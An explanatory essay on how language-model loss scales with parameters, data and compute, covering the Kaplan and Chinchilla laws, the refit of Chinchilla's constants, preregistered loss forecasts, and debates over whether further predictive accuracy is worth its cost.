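# How predictive accuracy scales with compute and data, and whether better prediction costs too much

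## Prediction, loss and the question of cost

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates how well a model predicts to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the computing power used to train it. Researchers find these formulas by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. In the best-known early example for language, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. Prediction error fell along smooth curves as the three inputs grew, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two leading figures in the industry, have said that these laws led them to build ever larger systems.

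The curves are also very flat. Each further gain takes a multiple of the compute or data needed for the last, and some authors conclude that better prediction is, or soon will be, too expensive. Another argument leads to a similar conclusion without measurements, based on what a learning agent can do to improve itself. Judging either argument requires a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Scoring a prediction

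A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a large body of real text. At each step, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with what actually came next, then adjusts the model to give that continuation a higher probability.

In an invented example, a model predicting the text "Snow is white" word by word gives "Snow" a probability of 0.01, "is" 0.5 and "white" 0.2. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the penalties are 4.605, 0.693 and 1.609, which add up to 6.908. Their average, 2.303, is the **loss**, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the same calculation. The loss is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

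Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the **perplexity**, which is 10 here. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten words at every step would have the same perplexity.

The loss uses logarithms because the probability of the whole text is the product of the three words' probabilities, 0.001, and logarithms turn that product into a sum that one can average over a text of any length. They also penalize misplaced confidence. A word that the model gave a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9 nats to the total loss when it appears, and a word that the model had ruled out completely would add an infinite amount.

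Now suppose a better model gives the same three words 0.02, 0.8 and 0.5. Its loss is 1.609 and its perplexity is 5. The perplexity has halved, but the loss has fallen by less than a third. Halving the loss would have required a perplexity of about 3.2. Much of the argument about cost uses phrases like "halving the error", and the cost of doing that depends heavily on which measure of error is meant.

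The relevant loss is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, because a model could memorise its training text. Kaplan's team held back 660 million tokens (units of text, defined below) for this purpose.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and a predictor assigns heads exactly that probability, the predictor's average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325 nats per toss. This is the **irreducible loss**, which neither more data nor a bigger computer can lower, because there is nothing left to learn about the coin.

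If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Of this, 0.368 is **reducible loss**, the total minus the irreducible part. The reducible loss is only 0.037 for a predictor that gives heads 0.8, but 0.144 for an overconfident one that gives 0.99. Loss distinguishes these two predictors from one that gives the correct 0.9, but accuracy doesn't, because all three would bet on heads every time and win 90% of their bets.

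The same split applies to text. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the general point that even an omniscient algorithm has a loss above zero when the data are partly random. This minimum loss is the entropy of the data. More data and a larger model can remove the rest, which is the average distance between the model's probabilities and the best possible ones, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret their own curves for images, video and mathematics the same way, as an entropy plus a divergence that shrinks with scale.

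The floor depends on what the predictor can see. Somebody who could film the coin leaving the thumb might do much better than 0.325, and Henighan's team found a different floor for the same photographs at each resolution. Nobody can calculate the floor for natural text, because the true probabilities aren't given as they are for the coin. Researchers have to infer it from the way a fitted curve bends. Kaplan's team fitted their curves with no floor, though they noted that the loss had to level off before reaching zero. Later the same year, Henighan's team could not get a meaningful estimate for language even from the largest models then in existence. Work since then does estimate the floor, but the estimate comes from a fitted curve and is subject to the fit's uncertainty.

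### Parameters, tokens and compute

The **parameters** of a model are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the model's size.

**Tokens** are the units of text a model processes, each about a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan's team used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16.2 billion words of web pages became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

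**Compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb from the same paper connects it to the other two. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token:

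$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take nearly 19 years on a machine that did a million billion operations per second. Chinchilla beat an earlier model, Gopher, on a wide range of tasks, even though Gopher used about the same compute, with four times the parameters and roughly a fifth of the tokens. Loss therefore depends on how compute is split between model size and data, as well as on the total. Researchers call a split compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

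### Power laws, and when they look straight

Most scaling laws have the form that Henighan's team used:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the resource (parameters, tokens or compute), $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, $x_0$ is a constant that sets the scale, and $\alpha$ is the **exponent**. The second term is a **power law**, which means that multiplying the resource by a given factor multiplies the reducible loss by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the resource halves the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.05, which is about what Kaplan's team fitted for compute, ten times the resource reduces it by only 11%.

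Subtract the floor and take logarithms of both sides:

$$\log(L - L_\infty) = \alpha \log x_0 - \alpha \log x$$

This is the equation of a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, which is why papers draw scaling laws on logarithmic axes. But the line is straight only for $L - L_\infty$. If the floor $L_\infty$ is not zero, the curve for the total loss $L$ slopes down at first and gradually levels off.

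The table compares this with two other kinds of return. The numbers are made up, and every column starts from a loss of 4. In the logarithmic column, each tenfold increase in the resource lowers the loss by 0.5. Both power laws have an exponent of 0.3. In the exponential column, every ten *additional* units of the resource halve the loss.

| Resource | Logarithmic returns | Power law, floor of 0 | Power law, floor of 2 | Exponential returns |
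|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.13 | practically 0 |

Nobody has measured exponential returns for language models. The word "exponential" can cause confusion here, because logarithmic returns are the same thing as exponential growth in the resources required. If each step of improvement takes ten times the resources, the requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps. Forethought finds this pattern in OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, where accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Under a power law with no floor, the requirement grows more slowly, as a fixed power of accuracy (taken as one divided by the loss). That power is 20 when the scaling exponent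 is 0.05, so doubling accuracy still takes about a million times the resources.

If a researcher assumed that the column with a floor of 2 had no floor, and calculated the exponent from each pair of neighbouring rows, the results would be roughly 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, even though the curve's underlying exponent is 0.3 throughout. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, call the floor a "pedestal". By their formula, the apparent exponent at any point equals the underlying exponent times the share of the loss that is still reducible. A curve with an underlying exponent of one third can therefore appear, at large scale, to have an exponent between 0.05 and 0.10. When two papers report very different exponents for much the same data, the reason may simply be that only one of them subtracted a floor.

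### Why prediction stands in for intelligence

Prediction and compression are the same task, which is one reason to base a debate about machine intelligence on guessing the next word. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor that stores a text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave the text. The two models above gave "Snow is white" probabilities of 0.001 and 0.008, so the first would need about ten bits to store it and the second about seven. Lowering the loss is therefore the same objective as shrinking the file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains this equivalence, and the idea goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951.

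*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that decompressing a file also requires the model, so a strict count of the compressed size should include the model's parameters. Chinchilla's parameters would fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the 96 gigabytes of text that Kaplan's team collected. Compression is relevant here because a text gets shorter only if the compressor has captured some regularity in it, not because anyone proposes to store web pages this way. The regularities in human writing include much more than spelling and grammar. For example, a predictor will put a high probability on 391 after "17 × 23 =" only if it can multiply or has seen the calculation before.

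Prediction is also useful for almost anything else an agent might want to do, because choosing between actions requires some idea of what each would lead to. Benthall (2017) centres his analysis in *Don't Fear the Reaper* on this point, and treats even hacking and social manipulation as partly a matter of predicting how computer networks and people will behave.

Developers still take perplexity seriously as a measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, described modern AI as mostly a set of methods for harnessing what comes out of training a compressor. He proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is still a stand-in for success at tasks. Raschka pointed out that the measurements OpenAI released with the proposal track only next-token prediction, though he was struck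 by how closely the two still seem to move together.

### Two claims about cost

The claim that gets the most attention is that measured returns are so poor that further accuracy would take too many resources. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) compare the loss to the error of a numerical simulation. They assume a scaling exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, and conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Their 2026 paper with Hansen applies the argument to energy. At that exponent, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, which they call unsustainable.

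Forethought does similar arithmetic on the same 2020 curves but doesn't draw that conclusion. It acknowledges in its essay that the scaling is extraordinarily inefficient, but argues that a big company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and that the run could be worth the price if the benefits were large enough. A small exponent doesn't show that the price exceeds what the accuracy is worth or that the curve will stay where it is, and the claim that better prediction costs too much depends on both.

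The other claim is that an agent cannot easily raise its own predictive power, whatever its design. Benthall makes it in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that improves itself faster and faster until it outstrips humanity. Bostrom calls a system's resistance to being made more intelligent "recalcitrance", and his scenario depends on recalcitrance staying low. Benthall argues that it is prohibitively high for prediction, because an agent that only rewrites its own algorithms soon reaches limits and must get new data and hardware from outside.

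That argument doesn't use scaling curves, so a flatter or steeper curve would not affect it. Coveney and Succi's argument rests on curves for one family of models, so a design with a better exponent would invalidate it. Benthall's conclusion is also narrower, because it covers only what an agent can do by changing itself. He leaves open how hard it is to get outside data, since that depends on the agent's environment.

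## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

### The first curves

Researchers saw prediction error fall along power laws well before anyone planned large language models around them. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, cite work from as early as 1993. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, credit the modern laws to Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and, soon after, to Kaplan and colleagues. The 2020 paper gave each resource a law of its own, which holds when the other two are plentiful:

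$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{2.7 \times 10^{28}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The law for compute assumes that the model is the best size for the compute budget. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by 6%, and doubling the compute by 3%. The large constants in these laws depend on the tokenization, so only the exponents carry over to other settings.

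Apart from its size, little about the network affected the loss. A wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of an equally large one with 48. Returns diminish if only model size or only data grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a higher loss from having too little data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" influenced practice most through its advice on how to use compute. It found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute, and the amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text, and stop well before the loss levels off. Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three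 trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla's three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and training data.

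In the first method, they trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had trained on so far. A power law fitted to those points gives the best model size for any compute budget.

In the second method, the researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. On a given budget, a small model can be trained on a lot of text but is too small to make full use of it, while a large model can be trained on relatively little. As model size increases, the loss therefore falls and then rises, tracing what is known as an IsoFLOP curve. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget.

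For the third, they fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of all the runs. The exponents came out as follows:

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest points on the training curves | $C^{0.50}$ | $C^{0.50}$ |
| Valleys at fixed compute | $C^{0.49}$ | $C^{0.51}$ |
| One formula for all runs | $C^{0.46}$ | $C^{0.54}$ |
| Kaplan and colleagues | $C^{0.73}$ | $C^{0.27}$ |

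If both exponents are 0.5, ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The ratio of tokens to parameters then stays the same at every compute budget, and was about 20 in these experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which beat Gopher, but this was only one comparison at large scale. They also found that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at their highest budgets, so even their estimate may favour models that are too large.

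### The formula and its constants

The formula in the third method has become the standard way to write a scaling law for language models:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first term, $E$, is the irreducible loss. The second is the extra loss from using a model with only $N$ parameters, even with perfect training, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. Increasing only the model size or only the amount of text therefore leaves the loss above $E$.

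Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They worked from a published chart that showed each run's loss by the colour of its dot. From the image file they recovered 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01 nats, then set aside five outliers and fitted the formula to the rest. The original values below are the unrounded ones they found in comments in the source file of Hoffmann's paper.

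| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the other two methods implied 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The range given for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

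The cause was a mistake in the curve fitting. The program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that it stopped searching too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding introduced another error, because printing 0.2849 as 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The refit removes the contradiction and gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Its constants are the better ones to use, though the standard error on $B$ is more than half of $B$.

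### Splitting a budget

The best split follows from the formula and the rule that training costs $C = 6ND$. With a fixed budget, choosing the model size also fixes the data, since $D = C/(6N)$. Substituting this leaves a formula in $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As $N$ grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The minimum is where the derivative is zero, and rearranging gives

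$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost data would cost. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

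If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both powers are one half, and model size and data grow in proportion. The refitted values give powers of 0.51 and 0.49.

Putting $N_{opt}$ and $D_{opt}$ back into the formula shows how loss depends on compute alone. Both reducible terms turn out to shrink at the same rate:

$$L_{opt}(C) = E + K C^{-\gamma}, \quad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $K$ is a constant. With the refitted constants, $\gamma$ is 0.178, roughly half of either $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The reason is that a tenfold increase in compute has to pay for both resources, so each grows only about threefold. The original constants give 0.155. Barkeshli and colleagues analysed the recovered runs without assuming any formula, by training a small neural network to interpolate between them, and got 0.16. So the exponent for compute is somewhere around one sixth, and each tenfold increase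 removes roughly a third of the reducible loss.

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, dividing by six gives 9.6 × 10²², and the refitted constants give a $G$ of about 0.12. The best model for that budget has about 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. The next table compares the loss that the formula predicts for this model, Chinchilla and Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
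|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |

Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03 nats, but its shortage of data raises that loss by about 0.055. The difference in the final column is small, but the curve is so flat that a compute-optimal model could match Gopher's predicted loss with roughly half the compute.

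The floor makes up about 92% of the predicted loss at the optimum, so the other 8%, the reducible part, is hard to estimate precisely. With Hoffmann's original constants, the same budget gives a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.918 nats. That total differs from the first prediction by only 3%, but its reducible part is more than 40% larger, at 0.225 nats instead of 0.157.

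### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The gap between $C^{0.73}$ and $C^{0.50}$ is large enough to misdirect most of a training budget, and it took several years to explain.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and Kaplan's partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until the end of the run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of training length. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run designed to end there. Using these mid-run losses to judge shorter runs makes training on less data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann's team also suspected that model size mattered, because many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million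 parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

Later work points mainly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and these lists are its embedding parameters. Kaplan's team left them out of $N$ because this gave cleaner curves. The omission makes little difference for a large model. With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (the number of values it keeps for each token) has about 0.4 billion embedding parameters and 64 billion others. But in a network with 8 layers and a width of 512, embeddings make up about half of the total.

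That distorts the exponent. From the smaller of these networks to the larger, the full parameter count grows about 1,270-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 2,560-fold. Plotting the second count against compute would therefore suggest that model size should grow much faster than it should. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study under Kaplan's conditions, with small models and no embeddings in the count, and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

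Porian, Wortsman and colleagues took an experimental approach in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, published the same year. They reproduced Kaplan's law on two sets of web text, then corrected the length of the warmup, optimizer settings that didn't suit every model size, and Kaplan's compute count, which had left out the network's last layer. With all three corrections, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

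Kaplan's warmup was longer than the entire training run that Chinchilla's rule recommends for some small models. At the usual batch size, the 3,000 warmup steps take about 1.6 billion tokens, while the rule recommends training a model with 50 million parameters on only 1 billion.

Porian's team also disputed the idea that learning rate decay explained Kaplan's result. Evidence from Barkeshli and colleagues supports them, at least for shallow models. Barkeshli's team trained two-layer networks with the same type of schedule throughout. When they left embeddings out of the parameter count, the best model size grew as $C^{0.74}$, almost exactly as Kaplan had found. When they included embeddings, model size and data grew at nearly equal rates. They acknowledge that schedules may matter more in deeper networks.

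The Chinchilla ratio has held up well since then. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs printed beside them. Two other ways of counting still gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, which left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a fixed number, which is roughly what including or omitting embeddings does, moved $\alpha$ anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio then changed as budgets grew.

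### How fits go wrong

Leaving out the floor is probably the most consequential mistake in estimating how steeply loss falls. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with and without a floor on six models from Pythia, an openly published series, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Without the floor, the exponent was only about half as large and the mean squared error was almost ten times higher.

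The same effect accounts for much of the apparent gap between Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050 and the refitted 0.178. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the refitted law puts the total loss at 2.55, of which 0.74 is reducible. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the total loss at that point would have a slope of 0.178 × 0.74 / 2.55, or about 0.051. The close match with Kaplan's exponent is partly luck, because the two teams used different text and tokens.

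The parabolas in Hoffmann's second method are another source of error. A parabola is symmetrical, but the loss curve it is fitted to is steeper on one side unless $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the parabola's lowest point can miss the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found this bias even in noise-free artificial data. They applied the correction to Meta's published results for Llama 3, whose training budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The biased method would recommend too small a model and waste the equivalent of 6.5% of the budget, which is tolerable on a run of that size. They price the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

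A deeper doubt concerns the formula itself. Because it simply adds a size term to a data term, it assumes that a larger model brings the same benefit however much text it trains on. Kaplan's team had proposed a joint law in which the two interact:

$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $N_c$ and $D_c$ are the large constants in the separate laws for size and data, and $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the exponents 0.076 and 0.095.

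*Skaling* (2026) revives this kind of coupling and combines it with exponents like Chinchilla's. Its main test of extrapolation used each formula to predict the loss of the 112 runs with the most compute in a large collection, based on the runs with less. The coupled law was off by 0.60% on average, and the additive law by nearly four times as much. The additive law's error was largest, at 3.47%, when the split between model size and data was near the optimum, which is where developers most want to use it.

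The recovered Chinchilla runs show a similar weakness in the standard formula, which uses one data exponent $\beta$ for all model sizes. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the effect of data separately for each size, $\beta$ mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. They recommend dropping the formula for predictions. But it gives nearly the same optimal split of compute between model size and data as their neural network, which suggests that the advice on this split is more reliable than the formula's individual constants.

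In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that they varied in equation, training setup and fitting method, each of which can change the resulting law. Quite different constants can also match the same runs almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) addresses this problem and includes a procedure for finding the highest prediction at a larger scale among all the fits that come close enough to the best one.

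### A forecast registered in advance

Predicting a training run's loss in advance is much harder than fitting a curve to finished runs, and OpenAI attempted it with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute, then used it shortly after GPT-4's training began to predict the final loss on an internal codebase. The prediction was highly accurate, but OpenAI published it together with the result, so outsiders could not verify that the prediction came first.

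In a more open test in 2026, Marin, a project that trains language models in public, built a set of models called Delphi and registered its forecast for the largest one beforehand. Marin based the forecast on 81 runs of smaller models at seven compute budgets, which *Ambiguous Fits* lists as ranging from 3.28 × 10¹⁸ to 3.64 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget the team varied the model size, as in Chinchilla's second method, and deliberately made some runs unbalanced. One had 6.7 billion parameters and only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Such runs use compute inefficiently, but they are needed to find which model size gives the lowest loss at each budget.

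The team kept seven larger runs, at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, out of the fit. Some repeated the same design with a different random starting point. A fixed recipe determined all the training choices from the compute budget, including a learning rate adjusted for the length of the run. This mattered because a badly chosen learning rate at one scale would bend the curve, as the dispute over Kaplan's exponents had shown.

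The largest run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens, about 25 tokens per parameter, using 10²³ FLOP. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public description of one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Marin also extended the method to benchmark scores, which requires a further step from loss to accuracy.

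Delphi's forecast error of 0.2% is small compared with how far the loss probably fell between the ladder and the final run. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of that fall, although Delphi used different text and tokens. Under that law, the loss falls from 2.42 to 2.03 between 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP. An error of 0.2% would be about 0.004 nats, or 1% of the fall, so the forecast must have captured the shape of the curve very well. But the returns are poor, since over 300 times the compute lowers the loss by only 16%. Delphi is strong evidence that developers can know in advance what a larger run will achieve, but it doesn't show whether the result is worth the cost.

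The accuracy of these predictions also depends on the formula. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, tested two formulas on Marin's records of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On models larger than those in the fit, the standard Chinchilla formula missed the final loss by an average of 0.058 nats, compared with 0.035 for a formula that also accounts for how sparsely a model uses its parameters.

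Marin has since registered another forecast, this time for a mixture-of-experts model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The team registered a loss of 2.252 before the launch. The actual loss was lower, so the forecast was too high.

Other groups have also measured losses close to a fitted curve. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the best loss at each compute budget in the scaling ladder was within 0.5% of the compute-optimal curve, and runs larger than those in the fitted range continued to follow it.

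A tougher test is under way on a Marin model with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The project's official law extrapolates from just four smaller runs. By late September 2026, with almost 15% of the training done, Li and Liu found that the law's predictions of the loss were off by an average of 0.058 nats over 14 checkpoints. Their own forecast was off by 0.022, but it had the advantage of using the run's first few measurements. Without those measurements, their method's average error was 0.079, worse than the official law's.

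## What a small exponent means for the price of accuracy

A developer who can forecast a larger model's loss still has to decide whether the improvement is worth paying for. Two pessimistic answers start from the curves that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The philosopher Toby Ord gave one in January 2025 in his Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*, and Coveney and Succi gave the other that July.

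### The twentieth power

Ord notes that in Kaplan's charts, the resources vary over many orders of magnitude while the loss varies over only about half of one. The loss appears to fall steadily because both axes are logarithmic and each chart is cropped so that its line runs from corner to corner. Any power law would look the same when plotted this way.

To put a price on this, he uses the measure of accuracy mentioned earlier, one divided by the loss. With Kaplan's exponent for compute, this gives

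$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

where $C$ is compute, $a$ is accuracy and $k$ is a constant. Kaplan's chart shows the price of doubling accuracy directly: the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. The same calculation gives roughly the 11th power for data and the 13th for parameters. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if its cost grows that fast, as Ord notes, because the powers they normally deal with seldom exceed 3.

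The arithmetic is correct, but the reciprocal of the loss is only one possible measure of accuracy. When the loss falls from 6 to 3 nats, the perplexity falls from 403 to 20. Measured by perplexity, the same millionfold increase made the model 20 times better rather than twice as good.

### The comparison with Monte Carlo

Coveney and Succi work on computer simulation, where researchers routinely ask how fast an error shrinks as they spend more. Their yardstick is the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples. Its error falls with the square root of the number of samples, an exponent of 1/2. In general, cutting an error by a factor $r$ takes $r^{1/\alpha}$ times the effort. For a tenfold cut, that means:

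- 10² = 100 times the effort at the Monte Carlo exponent of 1/2
- 10¹⁰ times at 0.1, the value they assume for language models
- 10²⁰ times at 0.05, Kaplan's exponent for compute.

Scientists already struggle with the factor of 100. At an exponent of 0.1, a developer who doubled the data every year would take ten years to double the information gained from it.

The same paper compares language models favorably with simulations that divide space into a grid. For a standard (second-order) grid method, the error exponent is 2 divided by the number of dimensions, which is worse than 0.1 above 20 dimensions. By the paper's count, a text of 100 ten-letter words has 1,000 dimensions, so a grid method would need an unrealistic hundredth-order accuracy to keep up. An exponent of 0.1 is therefore good for such a hard problem, but the paper argues that it is still too low in absolute terms. The paper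 doesn't claim that progress has stopped. It defines a true wall as a change in the exponent's sign, so that more resources make the results worse, and accepts that this hasn't happened.

### Subtracting the floor

Both calculations apply an exponent to the total loss, using a law with no floor. If there is a floor, halving the total loss may be impossible, however much compute and data are used. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the irreducible loss is 1.82 nats, so no model could reduce a loss of 2.5 to 1.25. This limit would not be a flaw in the model. The earlier coin predictor, which gave heads a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, had almost nothing left to learn and still couldn't halve its loss.

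Reducible loss is the fairer test, and its compute exponents are larger, about 0.155 to 0.178. The table shows what each exponent implies.

| What is being reduced | Exponent | Cost of halving it | Cost of a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, Kaplan's law for compute | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |
| Total loss, Coveney and Succi's assumption | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| Reducible loss, original Chinchilla constants | 0.155 | 87 times | 2.8 million times |
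| Reducible loss, refitted constants | 0.178 | 49 times | 410,000 times |
| Monte Carlo error | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

Paying 50 to 90 times as much to halve what remains is steep, but it is a long way from a million. It is also close to something developers have repeatedly done. Ord puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of roughly 70 each time, and describes each step as a very perceptible leap. For compute-optimal models with those budgets, the refitted law predicts total losses of 2.20, 1.99 and 1.90. The total falls by 9% and then 5%, while the reducible part more than halves each time, from 0.38 to 0.18 to 0.08. (The real GPT models used other text and other splits between size and data, so these are not their actual losses.)

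Ord noticed that the compute curve in the Chinchilla results bends on logarithmic axes, and concluded that the scaling is even worse than a power law. He is right about the total loss, but a floor on the loss produces this kind of bend.

### How far to trust the floor

However, the floor is only an extrapolation from a fitted curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as descriptions of a particular experiment, because different settings can give different slopes.

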